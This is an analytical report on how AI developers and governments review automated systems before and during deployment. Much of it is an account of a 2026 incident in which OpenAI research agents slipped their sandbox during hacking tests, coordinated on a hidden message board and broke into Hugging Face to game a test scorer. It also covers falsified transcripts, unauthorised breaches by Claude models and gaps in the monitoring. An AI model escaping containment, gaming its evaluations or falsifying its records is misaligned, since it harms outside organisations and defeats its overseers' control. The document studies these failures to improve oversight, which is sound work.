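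The hospital could not have known these figures before it deployed the system, so anyone deciding how long to test it would have had to guess D as well as p and L. D is also easy to overlook, because if a patient dies while a good system is still under review, nobody is likely to connect the death with the review. An inquiry into a death caused by a faulty system, by contrast, may identify the fault and the person who approved the system.

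Organisations can often reduce D by reviewing earlier. A check done while engineers are still building the system need not delay its launch. The Australian lawyers warned about income averaging even earlier, when there was no finished system to delay.

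## OpenAI's agents in 2026: incidents before release, and a release that was stopped

An AI agent can affect live systems long before its developer releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review at public release would not have covered it.

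An agent in training practises tasks on computers that may connect, directly or indirectly, to its developer's network. During testing, the developer may remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI's staff also use agents to write code inside the company. The July attack arose from tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI runs to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so its own review process caused the harm. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet.

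The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

In May, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and had also been used for GPT-4o. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because they depended on files the agents could not reach, but the agents kept trying. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

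Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used login details they had found online to create pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but unreleased agents were already acting on another company's live system more than six weeks before it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw both |
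| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity made the internal service fail | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, then rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | Staff allowed the restart |
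| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Staff did not recognise the problem |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff stopped the tests, connected them with the attack and told Hugging Face |

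According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a United Nations panel's brief, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's technical report suggests that some staff understood much of this by 27 June. By then, responders had linked the alert to a particular test and knew that agents were using the internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Yet when the service failed a week later, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered.

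The on-call staff may have let the test continue because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere could have seemed normal. That explanation is less convincing for the message board, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone.

The staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which suggests that someone else was responsible for the decision, but OpenAI's report does not identify that person or whoever approved the restart on 7 July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, says that the company saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. That seems to combine two decisions, since the May sighting came during training and the advice to continue a hacking test came a month later.

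The July attack meets the strict test for predictability. The June alert was a dated record, made two weeks before the attack, of agents in the same kind of test communicating and moving beyond their limits. Anyone who reviewed the restart with that record would have known to look for both behaviors, though they could not have known from it that the agents would choose Hugging Face.

### The restart on 7 July

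OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed, but this was very weak evidence that later attempts would fail too. Even if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The agents could also change their approach after each failure. They reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed.

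A reviewer could have found other problems without discovering any unknown security flaw. The test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Staff could have found them by searching past results. Deleting them could have removed some that a new model could solve. A better remedy would have been to let an agent report that a task seemed impossible and stop without losing marks.

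OpenAI also had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company had left off other safeguards to measure the models' full ability. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which can be done without making a model worse at hacking. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

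This estimate could be too generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor used in its investigation with knowledge of what the agents had done. The monitor may therefore be better at spotting this attack than one built beforehand would have been. Still, the team that noticed the problem in May did so without such help, and asking them about the restart might have taken an hour.

### How the attack ended

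About 1,200 agents used the new message board and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

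Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and a few refused to join. Others noted the problem and continued. Refusals by individual agents are a poor basis for control, because one agent's refusal did not stop hundreds of others.

IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. METR found that many agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Both explanations could be true, but in neither did anyone at OpenAI decide to stop the attack. OpenAI did not receive the alert that led to its investigation until 19 July, six days after the main breach.

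Even then, OpenAI learned of its part almost by accident. Its staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July, but stopping all use of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, the company ended training and use of the model and others derived from it, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. A person with authority to stop a model therefore also needs a complete list of where it is running.

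On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a run. When its monitors raise a severe alert, the staff on call may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule depends on keeping false alarms rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If one agent in a thousand set off a severe alert by mistake, 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. Staff who deal with that many may stop acting on alerts, as Knight Capital's staff failed to act on the 97 e-mails. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. These would help when staff are absent, but not when they wrongly dismiss an alert.

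### Breaches found long afterwards

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it connected them with the attack. In another case, its agents gained access in June to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

OpenAI therefore disclosed the access between 10 and 40 days after learning of it, depending on when in August that was. A company needs some time to confirm what happened and whom it affected, but the owner of a system can't check its records for damage if it doesn't know about the access. The Australian government heard at least 10 weeks after the access, and some organisations delete their logs sooner than that.

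After OpenAI's disclosure in July, its competitor Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and also found breaches it had missed. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe three incidents, and a fourth found later, in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the incidents dated back to April.

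Anthropic already had the evidence but had not looked for it. Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably have missed all four incidents. If each appeared in only one transcript, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of them, and one who read a tenth of the collection would have had about a one-in-three chance. The practical way to find them was to search all the transcripts with software, which Anthropic could have done in April, as soon as it had transcripts to search. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

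These cases became public because the companies disclosed them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

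### What outsiders were able to check

METR's work on the July attack came closest to an independent investigation, but it did not cover OpenAI's decisions. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and could question staff. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

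OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked mostly at the last week of it. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. Before METR's report was published, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR would answer specific questions rather than search fully for root causes. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published version. METR said that none of the removals mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report.

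METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It also acknowledged that this had affected some of its editing choices, though it stands by its findings. The public still has only OpenAI's version of who let the tests continue.

In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on the same disclosures in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which presented the attack as a warning of one way people could lose control of AI systems. The panel published the report as an unedited advance version, offered options instead of recommendations, and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It found failures in several layers at once, including monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current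 Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI stopped work several times between July and September.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | ExploitGym, then all training and use of the research model | Its agents' part in the attack | Separate approval of each kind of work, with network limits, monitoring and review |
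| Two weeks in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack and the abilities of the coming Astra model | Time to strengthen and test the security of its research systems |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same concerns | Smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour |
| September | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training got past network limits on 20 September | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |

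News reports differ on the reason for the September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to the agent that escaped on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents only hours before the pause became public, so the escape and the summer incidents may both have contributed.

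OpenAI said the pauses involved substantial engineering work and significantly delayed its research, and it moved staff to security and safety. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less disruptive measure.

The conditions for restarting were weaker than the pauses. On 26 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest run while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and 23 days after that an agent got past the network limits in a training run. That may have been a different run, and one escape does not prove that the decision in August was unreasonable. But no one outside the company can check a condition like "confidence" in the safeguards. A published condition, such as a fixed number of escape attempts by testers with none succeeding, would have let others judge whether OpenAI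 had met it.

It is also hard to tell who made these decisions. OpenAI announced the pauses as company decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's practices, and a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said the committee was overseeing the review of the attack. These roles suggest that the final decision lay with the leadership, but they do not show who proposed each pause, whether anyone objected, or who approved the restart in August.

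### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Pre-deployment review worked as intended here, at least for the public. Staff tested for a specific danger and found it, and the company held back a product it had planned to launch within weeks. Before the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI had good results, and its only reason for concern was its testers' unease. The July attack had also made the danger easy to understand, since the agents involved had gone far beyond their assigned tasks. But the public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra comes mainly from press reports, which do not establish how often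 the model failed, what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted or who decided to hold it back.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

In September OpenAI proposed that frontier reinforcement-learning runs should continue only with a safety case, a documented argument that a run is safe enough. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Without such a rule, someone who sees a problem has to show that it is serious enough to justify stopping.

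The restart on 7 July is a good test of the proposal. A safety case for it would have needed to establish at least three things:

1. The agents could not reach the internet.
2. If they did, somebody would notice quickly.
3. Whoever noticed could stop the test.

OpenAI could have offered some evidence for the first claim, because it had just repaired the service and blocked the known routes. That evidence would have been wrong, but a reviewer might not have realised it. The second claim would have been much harder to defend, because the software that monitored agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. The third was also doubtful, because staff had seen a warning ten days earlier and let the test continue, and OpenAI's later plans included clearer rules on who could stop a run or approve a restart. A careful reviewer could therefore have refused the restart without knowing about the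 flaw that the agents would exploit next.

The proposal would not have applied to that restart, though, if OpenAI meant it to cover only reinforcement-learning runs. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, when OpenAI was no longer training the model. A rule about training would have covered the incidents in May and the escape on 20 September, but not the most serious attack. It would make more sense to require a safety case whenever a highly capable model can use tools, whether in training, testing or ordinary work inside the company.

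A safety case can also go out of date during a run, because training changes the model. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents, and probing of the systems around them, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A safety case approved on the first day would have described a better-behaved model than the one at the end. The case should therefore set limits in advance, such as the rate of unauthorised messages at which staff must stop the run. OpenAI plans to set such thresholds for its training runs.

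Transcripts may be unreliable evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A safety case that relies entirely on transcripts could miss misconduct that an agent has hidden, so it also needs evidence that agents cannot alter, such as separate network records.

The biggest risk is that a safety case becomes a form to fill in. The people who write it will usually want the run to continue, and they can choose which evidence to include. Knight Capital's compliance department confirmed that each of its listed controls worked but did not ask what would happen if the router failed. Someone with no stake in the run should therefore try to prove the safety case wrong, and be able to block the run if the writers have no answer. OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but access alone would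 not give them the power to block a run.

### Whether the reviews worked or came too late

Review arguably worked in these events. OpenAI tested its models for dangerous abilities and found those abilities before customers did. It reported no effect on customers' data or its products. It stopped the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The customer version of ChatGPT also has instructions and controls that the tests left out. When OpenAI added them in a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack the systems around them fell by a factor of more than 100.

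The opposing argument is that OpenAI noticed the danger but acted too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents. The panel found that basic security practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Future agents might understand the safeguards well enough to plan around them.

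For the July attack, the second argument is stronger. Tests should reveal danger before it reaches other people, but Hugging Face had to defend itself against these agents and announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed. OpenAI's staff had also seen the main warning signs by 27 June, so they did not need an attack on another company to learn that the sandbox was failing.

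The first argument holds for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the public never received the model. But shelving a release does not by itself stop a company from running the model internally, and the July attack began during internal use. The September pause did more to address that danger, because it covered training, testing and tool use inside OpenAI.

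## Rules that name who decides, and who may waive a review

OpenAI has not named the person who allowed its hacking tests to resume on 7 July 2026. A rule written beforehand could have settled who had to make that decision. Such a rule needs to state what triggers a review, who decides, who may waive the review and what record is kept. AI companies have written such rules for themselves, and governments have written them for welfare agencies, insurers and other users of automated systems.

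### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on deploying each model it covers to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A Safety Advisory Group first reads one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on the safeguards against them, then recommends whether to deploy the model. The decision-maker may reject this advice or act without it, so the group cannot, in the framework's word, "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which means they depend on the person they advise for reappointment.

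Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board may review decisions and demand information, but only the full board may reverse a decision. Two months earlier, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had said that the committee could delay a release by itself. The difference could matter if a release were hours away and only the committee had met.

OpenAI's framework applies when a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a set level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI adopted this version on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began to release the flattering GPT-4o update. The update almost certainly fell outside the framework, so the framework did not help decide whose judgement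 should prevail when the testers felt uneasy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A similar record for the July tests could have listed the agents gaining internet access as one such condition. Staff would then have had a written reason to stop on 8 July, if they had noticed that the agents were online.

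The same document makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and another in the EU, so a regulator knows which company to fine. But the document refers back to the older framework to identify the person who approves a deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The first is an improvement on checking models only before public release. The wording is looser on who decides, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

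OpenAI's strictest rule requires it to halt development of any model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level, which it had not done when it published the framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and described the required safeguards. OpenAI had paused some training in August, which is consistent with the rule. But it also decided for itself when Astra had reached that level and when the safeguards were sufficient, while preparing a new version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

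Even a good procedure needs people to carry it out. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

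The reason is competition. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a careful company that stops while its rivals continue may lose years of work and its position at the frontier without making the world any safer. A company with a large lead can stop for a while without losing that position, which explains the exception.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly decisions the company had made anyway, including a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but outsiders can identify in advance what would break a promise, which they cannot do with a record of good decisions.

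Anthropic specified in an April 2026 revision that it can still pause when it chooses. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by 30 November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company was not bound to do this, but its original promise also covered development.

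Under Anthropic's policy up to 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors, the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers, so management cannot pick a friendly one on its own. Anthropic's public log of policy changes does not include a power for the trust to stop a release (Anthropic, 2026).

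The log also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a rule has been triggered. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain trigger, because the company does the extra work without first having to settle whether it is required.

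### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2020. Before a system goes live, the department must answer a long questionnaire about it, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The system is then placed in one of four levels based on its score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Who must approve operation | Must a person make the final decision? |
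|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | No special approval | No |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | No special approval | No |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | The department's most senior official | Yes |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee | Yes |

A department can reduce its impact score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consulting the people affected and checking the quality of its data.

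Suppose a program compares people's declared income with their tax records and sends out demands for repayment. It affects many poor people and is hard for them to challenge, so it scores 58%, which is Level III. The department's top official would have to approve it, and a person would have to make each final decision. Now suppose the department earns 82% of the points for precautions. The program's score falls by 15%, to 49.3%, which is Level II. It may now issue demands without anyone looking at them, and the top official no longer has to approve it. Any system that scores between about 51% and 58% can drop out of Level III this way.

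Reducing the required human review in return for precautions is reasonable, and fewer departments might take precautions without that reward. But the reduction applies whatever the precautions were. Cleaning the data and holding a consultation would not fix a rule that averages annual income over fortnights, yet they could allow a department to remove the caseworker who might have noticed the problem.

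The peer review would still take place at Level II, which is the best feature of the scheme. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. An expert on benefits would probably have objected to income averaging, and a published objection is much harder to leave out of a cabinet paper than a private memo. But the department needs only to consult the expert and can proceed without their consent, so at Level II the Directive leaves the decision with whoever already ran the project.

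### The American waiver

The US government's rules for its own agencies are in memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system under realistic conditions before using it, and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system, train its operators and offer people an appeal. The agency must stop using any existing system that does not comply.

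An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must show in writing, based on an assessment of that system, that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer tracks all the agency's waivers, reports them to the budget office and publishes a summary.

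This is close to the recorded waiver defined at the start. The first ground for it is narrow. It would cover, for example, an agency that needs software tonight to find earthquake survivors, when a month of testing would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The second ground could cover much more, because almost any test gets in the way of the operation waiting for it.

Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. This exemption makes sense for a trial with volunteers, but less sense for a trial of fraud findings, because an accusation would affect people as much during the trial as after it.

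### Europe's duties, and their new dates

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that make high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires makers to design a system so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. The article refers to automation bias by name. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for authority is the most useful, given how often reviewers at the health insurers reportedly lacked it, but experiments suggest that people with all four can still miss a machine's errors.

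Article 27 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to requiring a review before deployment. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results, but the regulator does not have to approve them. A private employer that uses AI to choose job applicants does not have to write an assessment.

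The Act also allows a waiver. A national authority may let a high-risk system into use for a limited time before its conformity checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. Unlike in the American scheme, the official who grants the exception works outside the organisation that wants it.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There can be no record of how well organisations comply until the duties begin.

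| Rule | What triggers a review | Who decides | Who may make an exception | What record is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability | The chief executive or a designated person | The same person, by accepting the remaining risk | Reports to the advisory group, its decision and its reasons |
| Canada's Directive | Use of an automated system in an administrative decision | The department, its top official or the Treasury Board, depending on the level | The score can lower the requirements | A published assessment and, from Level II, a published peer review |
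| US memo M-25-21 | A significant effect on rights or safety | The agency | The chief AI officer | An impact assessment and a public summary of waivers |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | First use of certain high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | A national authority, in exceptional cases | An assessment, with its results sent to a regulator |

In most of these schemes, the organisation that wants the system also decides whether it may go ahead. The main exception is the Treasury Board's role at Canada's Level IV. Under OpenAI's framework, the person who accepts the remaining risk in effect grants a waiver too, although the company does not call it one.

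### Checking whether anyone complies

Anthropic has been more open than any other company about breaking its own rules. In October 2024, it reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and, in one area, failed to design tests around a safety margin that the policy required. It considered the risk minimal in every case.

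These lapses are small, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to have listed them, but the response deserves more attention. Anthropic extended the time allowed between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and made the policy more flexible. It may have been right that the work was being rushed. But a company that sets its own rules can also avoid violations by loosening them, and an outside reader cannot easily tell whether a change has improved a rule or weakened it.

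Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2026 the company added more ways to report and an informal way to ask whether something is a violation. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Employees can therefore check a decision in a way the public cannot, which is valuable as long as raising a concern does not harm their careers.

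A first check on a public agency is to count the assessments it has published. If a department runs 40 automated systems and has published ten assessments, someone can ask about the other 30. This works only if there is a reliable list of the 40. An honest waiver leaves a document, but a system that an official has classified as outside the rules appears in neither count, so an auditor should sample the systems that an agency says are exempt.

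### Approval from outside the organisation

Ben Green studied human oversight policies and found little evidence that they work. He proposed two steps before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. It would then need approval through a democratic process.

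The first stage would have caught the weakness in Michigan, where the state had no evidence that a mismatch in its records meant fraud. Robodebt is a harder case for the second stage, because elected ministers did approve that scheme, based on a paper that left out income averaging and the legal risk. Green's second stage depends on the first being public, so that people outside the agency can point out what is missing. The Royal Commission's recommendation that ministers should see any legal advice partly serves the same purpose.

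Democratic approval would also be slow, and a legislature cannot vote on every change to a program. A city council may know little about statistics. Democratic approval makes most sense for deciding whether to use a new kind of system on people who cannot avoid it. Ordinary peer review can handle later changes, unless they alter the rule that the legislature approved.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies have an outside supervisor with the power to stop training runs above a certain size, releases above a certain level of ability, and the use of agents outside a sandbox. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, so that no company paid for its own scrutiny. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to its board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could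 not dismiss them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues take banking as their model, where supervisors can ask questions, issue warnings and finally give orders. They concede that formal powers are not enough. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and so have an interest in the idea.

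Anthropic and OpenAI promised something weaker in September 2026, when both said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has since agreed terms with METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, except to data about users, legal matters and the design of the models. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic cannot forbid this but may ask METR to redact information in a few categories defined in advance.

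These are better conditions than METR had in its six-day investigation at OpenAI, when the company set the period and the questions. Evaluators who are there every day can ask about a restart before it happens. Anthropic has also approached other evaluators, and OpenAI has announced that it will let third parties assess its models.

None of this gives evaluators the power to stop anything. If METR's staff had been at OpenAI on 7 July and had objected to the restart, the company could have gone ahead anyway. They could have published their objection, which might have made a manager reconsider, but the attack began four days later, and a report takes longer than that to write. The companies would have to add a clause to the contract to let evaluators refuse a restart.

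### Two clocks and review debt

A supervisor who has the power to refuse a system still needs time to examine it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The reviewers would agree on what the check would cover before starting, because otherwise a company could shorten it whenever it ran late.

They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or deploys its next model before anyone has properly assessed the important doubts about the last one. They point out that a review taking longer than development does not prove danger.

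Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and a full check takes 90. With one team of reviewers, it will have finished six models by day 360 and checked three. A second team would eliminate the backlog, because reviewers could start on each model the day it was finished, but each check would still end 30 days after the next model was finished. To finish each check before the next model was ready, the company would have to shorten the check, start it during training or build models more slowly.

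They also call for each company to publish a rule on what must be complete before the next step can begin. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, but nobody had to resolve that finding before the hacking tests of late June or the restart in July. A rule that required someone to resolve it first would have applied at those two points at least.

Companies could cheat by starting the building clock late or defining the check narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this and want the supervisor to keep both clocks. A company without a supervisor could publish the figures and its definitions itself, which would at least show whether the gap was growing.

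### Whether the named person becomes a scapegoat

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making a named person responsible for every consequential decision. The danger is that a company names someone junior. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop. If a form had required a name, it could easily have been one of theirs, and that person would have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over.

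The remedy is to name the person with the power to refuse, and to record who gave them that power and what they were told. OpenAI's framework partly does this. It names the chief executive but also allows a designated person to decide, and if the designation isn't published, blame can later be shifted to someone more junior. The record that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and who overrode the objection. The public summary would identify the person responsible for the decision but protect the objectors, so that a junior employee could object safely.

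People who expect blame also become too cautious. Surgeons whose death rates are published can improve their figures by refusing the sickest patients, and an official who fears a scandal can refuse every new system, including those that would save lives. Judging officials on how they made a decision, rather than on its result, reduces this pressure. An official who read the evidence, answered the objections and approved a system that later failed should be able to show the record and keep their job. Some pressure will remain because newspapers will still name the official.

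A signature is also weak evidence that adequate checks were made, as Knight Capital's annual certificate showed. Naming someone is useful when that person has reason to ask questions before signing and enough time to get answers.

### When waivers become routine

An official who has granted 30 waivers without trouble will probably give the next one less thought. Even if each waiver is reasonable on its own, the agency can end up applying its testing rules to almost nothing.

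Expiry dates keep waivers from accumulating. An agency that grants 40 waivers a year will have 120 in force after three years if none expires, but only about 20 if each lapses after six months and nobody renews it. The renewal rate is then worth tracking. An emergency waiver should seldom need renewing, since the agency can do the skipped test once the emergency is over. If most waivers are renewed, either the rule is badly designed or the agency is ignoring it.

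Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents, which can keep running long after the person who started them has changed jobs. They propose that each agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A company that sells control tools paid for the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide, but forgotten software is a familiar problem, as when Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years.

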